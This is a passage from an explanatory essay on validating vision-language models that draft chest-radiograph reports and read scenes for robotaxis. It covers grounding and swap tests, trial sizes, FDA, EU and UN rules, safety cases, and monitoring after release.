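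Less severe events are more common, so measuring their rates takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the minimum at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes 161 million miles, a distance Waymo's fleet had passed by the end of 2025.

The human death rate is a debatable benchmark for robotaxis. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it includes motorcycles and trucks on every kind of road, whereas a robotaxi may stay on city streets.

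### What simulation and selected scenes can replace

A company can avoid some of this driving by splitting the risk into two parts:

failures per mile = sum over all kinds of scene of (encounters per mile × failures per encounter)

Staged scenes and simulation can measure how often the system fails per encounter. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and fails at one in 1,000 of them, buses add one failure per 10 million miles. Engineers can also test the rainy-night conditions that would take 150 million miles of driving to sample, and repeat the test for every new version of the software.

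Only real driving shows how often each scene occurs. In a city with three times as many school buses, the same model will have about three times as many failures involving them. Real driving also reveals scenes that nobody thought to list, which the calculated total leaves out even if they are dangerous.

A VLM may be better or worse at recognising a computer-drawn bus than a real one. The company can check this by rebuilding some recorded encounters in the simulator and comparing the model's answers on the real and simulated versions. It also can't count 299 versions of one simulated street as 299 cases if only the clouds differ.

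Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies alongside road tests, but they don't estimate how many road miles these other methods would save. They expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars reach the public, so they favour limited pilots, with rules that change as results come in.

### Whether good outcomes should be enough

A hospital manager might object that none of these tests matters if patients do better. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. On this view, a randomised trial with and without the system should settle the question, even if the model sometimes reaches the right answer for the wrong reason.

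The objection has force as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose a model reports a pneumothorax in 95% of affected patients who have a chest drain and in 30% of those who don't. If 80% of the affected patients in an intensive care unit have drains, its sensitivity is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%

and it will stay near 82% for as long as that mix lasts. In an emergency department where 10% have drains, the same model's sensitivity is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30% = 36.5%.

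Such changes happen in practice. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, the text-only model's tendency to answer Yes stopped helping its score on CheXpert, where most findings were absent. It scored 47.1% there, while always answering No would have scored 52.9%. A new scanner, request form or software update could make a shortcut fail in the same way, and the hospital might not notice because the drafts would read as well as before.

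The manager's trial would still be more informative than an accuracy score. In an accuracy test, the model gets credit for reporting a pneumothorax that doctors are already draining, but a trial that measured time to treatment would show almost no benefit from such reports.

But trials are often too small to settle questions about rare harms. If 10,000 patients take part and 4 in 1,000 have a large pneumothorax, about 20 patients with one will be in the group with the system. Even if none of those 20 is harmed because it was missed, the true rate of such harm among patients with a large pneumothorax could be as high as 14%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

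A trial should count for more than a grounding test when it randomises the intended patients, uses the same version and the same kind of user, and includes enough of the critical cases. Given such a trial, a poor occlusion score would be a weak reason to reject the system, since most of one experienced radiologist's correct answers stayed correct when the marked region was covered. A good grounding score also shouldn't justify relying on a system whose drafts made radiologists miss more findings. In driving, no company can complete a trial that measures deaths before release, so the initial decision has to depend more on tests of particular scenes.

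If the premium is zero because the model's drafts never depend on the radiograph, any benefit in the trial must come from something else, such as less typing or a layout that works as a checklist. The hospital could give another group of radiologists a fixed template and compare the results. If that group does just as well, the template is the better choice because it can't add a made-up finding.

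A trial takes months, while the controls and swaps take hours once the test set exists. The hospital can therefore rerun these tests after every update and whenever it buys a new scanner. It can then repeat the trial if a result changes by more than a preset amount.

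## What medical-device and vehicle rules require

A hospital or robotaxi company can choose to run such tests. Regulators mostly ask for evidence that a product is safe and works for its stated use, and they let the manufacturer choose the tests. The main EU laws don't mention a test that changes the image while the question stays fixed, and neither do the published accounts of the newest US and UN texts. A manufacturer could still use such a test to support the broader claims that these texts require.

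### Scan-reading software in the United States

US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules, but not software intended to analyse a medical image, as Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains. A VLM sold to draft radiology reports is therefore a medical device, and its manufacturer needs FDA authorisation. The usual route for radiology software is a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

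In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what a submission for an AI-enabled device should contain. The draft warns that models may rely on correlations with no plausible biological mechanism. A model that infers a pneumothorax from a chest drain does this. The draft also recommends checking performance in subgroups, such as different hospitals, input devices, sexes and ages. Reporting results separately for patients with and without a drain would expose this shortcut, but only if the manufacturer had thought to check for drains. Erasing the pneumothorax from the image can show that the model relies on other evidence, even if nobody has guessed what that evidence is.

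FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, and this document is still a draft. The agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalising the draft and drafting guidance on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, sets out the agency's current thinking on generative systems but is neither guidance nor policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the paper says such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing. The FDA paper considers assessing them somewhat as doctors are assessed, with benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Manufacturers would have to test the finished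 product, because results for the underlying foundation model alone wouldn't be enough.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, lists the ten proposed benchmark elements. Several concern failures discussed earlier, such as false confidence and settling on a diagnosis too soon. The robustness element covers repeated runs, paraphrased questions and reordered inputs. These checks mostly change the text and keep the evidence the same, whereas a grounding test changes the evidence and keeps the text the same. LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question about a finding in the radiograph audit, so it would have given the same answer in every repeated run.

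Under the FDA's discussion paper, riskier software would need more evidence. The risk depends on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that drafts a radiology report leaves the decision to a radiologist, but a missed pneumothorax can kill the patient. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk would require. The law firm expects formal policy to take months or years. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments.

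The FDA has been firmer about keeping its review of conventional radiology AI. In April 2026 it refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review when the manufacturer already had a clearance for a similar product. Carey describes the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For one type of this software, every submission that the FDA cleared over several years had first been put on hold, in each case partly because of deficient test methods or results. Many of these submissions came from manufacturers that already had an authorised product. The holds show that experienced companies often submit inadequate tests, though not that their products were unsafe.

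Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would easily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA rejected this because the patient's true condition may become clear only after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. The mammography experiments support the FDA, since readers who used software found fewer of the cancers it missed than they did unaided.

### Chatbots that patients use

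The FDA regulates a product according to its intended use, so a general chatbot may fall outside device rules even if patients upload X-rays to it. If the company promoted the chatbot for reading X-rays, the decision-support exemption wouldn't apply, both because the software analyses images and because the exemption covers only tools for health professionals.

The discussion paper doesn't settle where this boundary lies. Covington notes that it allows for some generative healthcare tools to fall outside the agency's focus but doesn't identify them. The paper treats tools for patients as potentially riskier, because patients may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. Innolitics adds that, in the agency's view, a line such as "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make advice less directive. Even so, a patient who asks a general chatbot about a scan may have less protection than a radiologist using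 a regulated product, although the radiologist is better able to spot an error.

Software that never receives the image may be exempt from review. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and removed automation bias from the factors that affect whether a program qualifies for the exemption. A program that reads a VLM's draft report and suggests follow-up to a doctor might qualify, because it processes only text. It could then pass on an image-reading error without ever having been reviewed.

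It is also unclear how much generative AI the FDA has authorised. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no marketed medical device used it in a regulated way. Innolitics describes an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model for conversation and fixed rules for the medical protocol. The two accounts may differ only over whether such a product counts as a regulated use of generative AI. Neither describes a cleared VLM that writes radiology reports.

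### Medical devices in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that informs a diagnosis generally needs an assessment by an independent organisation, called a notified body, before it goes on sale. The manufacturer has to show that the software is reliable, that its results are repeatable, and that its clinical benefits outweigh its risks. Repeatability alone is weak evidence that a model reads images correctly. A model that writes "No pneumothorax" for every patient gives perfectly repeatable results, so the clinical evidence has to reveal that it misses cases.

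The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI that needs assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers will have to manage known risks, use suitable data, keep automatic logs and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They will also have to design systems so that the people supervising them can stay aware of automation bias. A swap test could help demonstrate accuracy and robustness, but the Act doesn't require one.

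These duties won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. EU lawmakers considered removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements but decided against it. Under a grace period described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a product sold before August 2028 can stay exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. The MDR is therefore the main safeguard for the next year and a half, and for longer for some products.

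### One stopped school bus under the vehicle rules

Suppose a school bus has stopped with its stop arm out and low sun behind it. A robotaxi's cameras and computers are all working as designed, but its VLM misreads the bus as parked with its signals off, and the car drives past.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, where a system is unsafe even though nothing has broken. The developer has to identify conditions that can trigger the error, such as low sun, and then improve the system or restrict when it drives. The developer also has to look for dangerous scenes that nobody has thought of yet. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals more specifically with AI in road vehicles. In the bus example, a developer following it would examine the model's training and test data, which might contain very few stop arms in low sun.

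To follow UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, a developer must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer must also track indicators that could show the argument is wrong, such as how often a car moves while a school bus's stop arm is out. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable rate or require a particular image test. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

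The UN's new rules make the safety case a condition of approval. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 covers passenger cars, buses and goods vehicles. A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, has much the same requirements and is open to countries that use other approval systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises them: a system for managing safety, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release.

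Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts rely more on these elements than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. A company would therefore have to argue that its cars safely handle encounters like the one with the school bus, but could choose how to test the VLM. The quality of the evidence depends heavily on whether the approval authority asks the right questions. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

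Countries still have to apply the rules or bring them into national law. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead of seeking approval for each model. After release, NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was active shortly before or during impact. The 2025 version gives them five days to report the most serious crashes. If the robotaxi passes the bus without hitting anyone, there is no crash to report. Most public information about Waymo's school bus violations came from other sources, including a school district's records.

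### A safety case for one claim in each field

A good safety case also states what would prove it wrong. These two use figures from the test plan for the hospital and the robotaxi company:

| | Draft reports on chest radiographs | Robotaxi behind a school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system misses fewer than 1 in 100 large pneumothoraces in adults at this hospital | The car illegally passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses |
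| Argument | It misses few in a test on similar patients, and it responds to the pneumothorax itself, so the result should carry over | The VLM recognises the bus's signals or abstains, and the car waits in either case |
| Evidence | At most 2 misses in 628 cases; the model stops reporting the finding when testers erase it | No failures in 2,995 encounters; the VLM's answer changes when the stop arm comes out |
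| Doubt that would defeat it | The model relies on chest drains | The VLM relies on children near the bus, or the car moves despite a correct answer |

The hospital's evidence could look sound even if the doubt were justified. Suppose staff forgot to exclude patients with drains, and 600 of the 628 had one. The model finds all 600 and misses 2 of the other 28. It passes with an overall miss rate of 0.3%, but it misses 7% of the patients without a drain, and the true miss rate for such patients could be as high as about 21%.

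The grounding test supports the expectation that the model's accuracy on the 628 test cases will carry over to future patients. Testers erase the pneumothorax from the image to check whether the model was right for a reason that will still apply when fewer patients have drains. If the model still reports a pneumothorax, the hospital can't make the claim until it has checked whether the editing left traces of the disease or the model used something else. Running the model on new radiographs taken before any drain was inserted would help distinguish these explanations.

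In the driving case, testers could take frames in which children stand beside a bus with its stop arm out and erase only the children. The VLM should still report that the arm is out. Testers could then use a frame that shows the children before the arm came out, and the VLM should no longer report it as out. A VLM that passes both tests is unlikely to be inferring the stop arm from the children.

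To address the other doubt in the table, that the car moves despite a correct answer, the company has to test the whole car. The argument also depends on the car continuing to wait after it abstains, so the company's evidence has to cover the remote workers who answer the car's requests for help.

### Monitoring after release

A safety case describes the system and its surroundings at one point in time. Afterwards, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or the foundation model's developer may update the model.

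The first requirement is a log detailed enough to reconstruct an error. For a draft report, it should record which images reached the model, the exact prompt and model version, the draft, and the signed report. If a draft describes clear lungs in a patient with a pneumothorax, the log then shows whether the model misread the radiograph or never received it, which a log of the drafts alone can't show. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, and the UN rules require cars to store data on safety-relevant performance, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes. For the school bus, that data would need to include the camera images, because a stored label such as "bus, parked" wouldn't show whether the stop arm was visible.

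Automatic checks for missing or mismatched images can also confirm that each image shows the right body part. Gradual changes are harder to catch. The FDA's draft calls differences between the inputs in use and those a developer worked with "data drift", which can lower performance without users noticing. A program that compares new radiographs with older ones can detect a new scanner, but it can't detect that the model ignores radiographs from both the old scanner and the new one.

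Some of this work falls to hospitals. In May 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026). The parameter is a professional standard, not a law. It calls for an inventory of AI tools, local tests before use, and monitoring for drift and safety risks, according to the news summary *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026).

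The EU's MDR requires manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient dies. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Under either set of rules, a missed finding goes unreported if nobody discovers it.

Random checks find few of these errors. Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest radiographs a year, of which 200 (4 in 1,000) show a large pneumothorax. The model misses 10 and radiologists correct 8 of those, so 2 signed reports a year are wrong. If a second radiologist rereads a random 2% of all reports, the sample will contain one of these errors about once in 25 years. The hospital would learn more by reviewing the 8 corrections, which are kept in the log, and by looking up patients who received a chest drain soon after a report of "no pneumothorax".

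### Retesting after an update

A model can also change while the images stay the same. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will test them and what effects they might have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A grounding test would fit well in the plan's test section. The manufacturer could commit to releasing an update only if the swap specificity premium for each critical finding stays above a stated level. An update that raised overall accuracy by strengthening the language prior would then fail.

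Such a plan works less well if a different company controls the foundation model and can change it without warning. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device manufacturers could detect and respond to these changes. It also suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily submit a file of confidential information to the agency, including commitments to announce updates. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges in the paper that developers have limited incentive to disclose such details.

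In 2024 Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes to the model. If the model runs without random sampling, even unlabelled images would be useful, because an unchanged model should give nearly the same answers each night. Labelled swap pairs would also show whether a change had made the model depend less on the image. The manufacturer would need to keep some cases in reserve, because images sent to an outside company every night could later be used for training.

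Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this trade because studies before release cover only one version and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, though the firm would also benefit from a cheaper route to market. Monitoring covers more patients than any study. But Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026) reports that the limits of monitoring after release were among the FDA's reasons for refusing Harrison.ai's petition four months earlier. The pneumothorax example shows one of those limits. The trade seems safer for errors that users can see, such as badly worded reports, than for findings missing from reports that look normal.

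### Whether grounding tests should be compulsory

One argument for a legal requirement is that buyers can't tell from a model's accuracy or explanations whether it misreads images. A developer whose model does well on public benchmarks has little commercial reason to publish a test that makes the model look worse. If every developer had to report results from the same control tests, hospitals could compare products, and regulators could ask about weak results before patients were involved.

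Cost is a reasonable objection to only some of these tests. The text-only control, the missing-image test and the swaps reuse images that a manufacturer already needs for its accuracy tests. Collecting cases with rare findings and having specialists label them costs much more, although a manufacturer also needs these cases to measure sensitivity. Studies with radiologists cost the most, and a rule could require them only for products whose errors would do the most harm.

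A more serious problem is that the tests are immature. Radiologists vary widely when a rectangle covers the finding, and software that erases a lesion may leave traces of it. A regulator that set a pass mark for either test now could reject good systems. Developers could also train their models on the same kind of edit, as Gurram did, and nobody could be sure that the skill carried over to ordinary scans. The EU's experience also suggests caution. A key reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties was that many of the technical standards needed to apply them didn't exist yet, as Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains.

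Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that regulation slows access to AI. The company cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe or Asia-Pacific, and attributes the difference to regulation. Harrison.ai would benefit from lighter rules, and payment and hospital software could also explain part of the gap. But delay does harm patients if a useful tool could have found their disease sooner. This argument is stronger against long trials than against controls that take a few hours.

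These objections justify different requirements for different tests. The missing-image test is ready for a pass mark, because a system should never describe a scan it didn't receive. For the text-only control and the swaps, regulators could require manufacturers to publish results for each critical finding, and set a pass mark only once there is enough experience to do so. Evidence from occlusion and erasure could remain optional for now. In the United States, the FDA could include the compulsory tests in the generative AI guidance it plans to draft. Under the UN rules, an approval authority could already ask for paired frames of a school bus, one with its stop arm out and one with it in, when it reviews a company's safety case.
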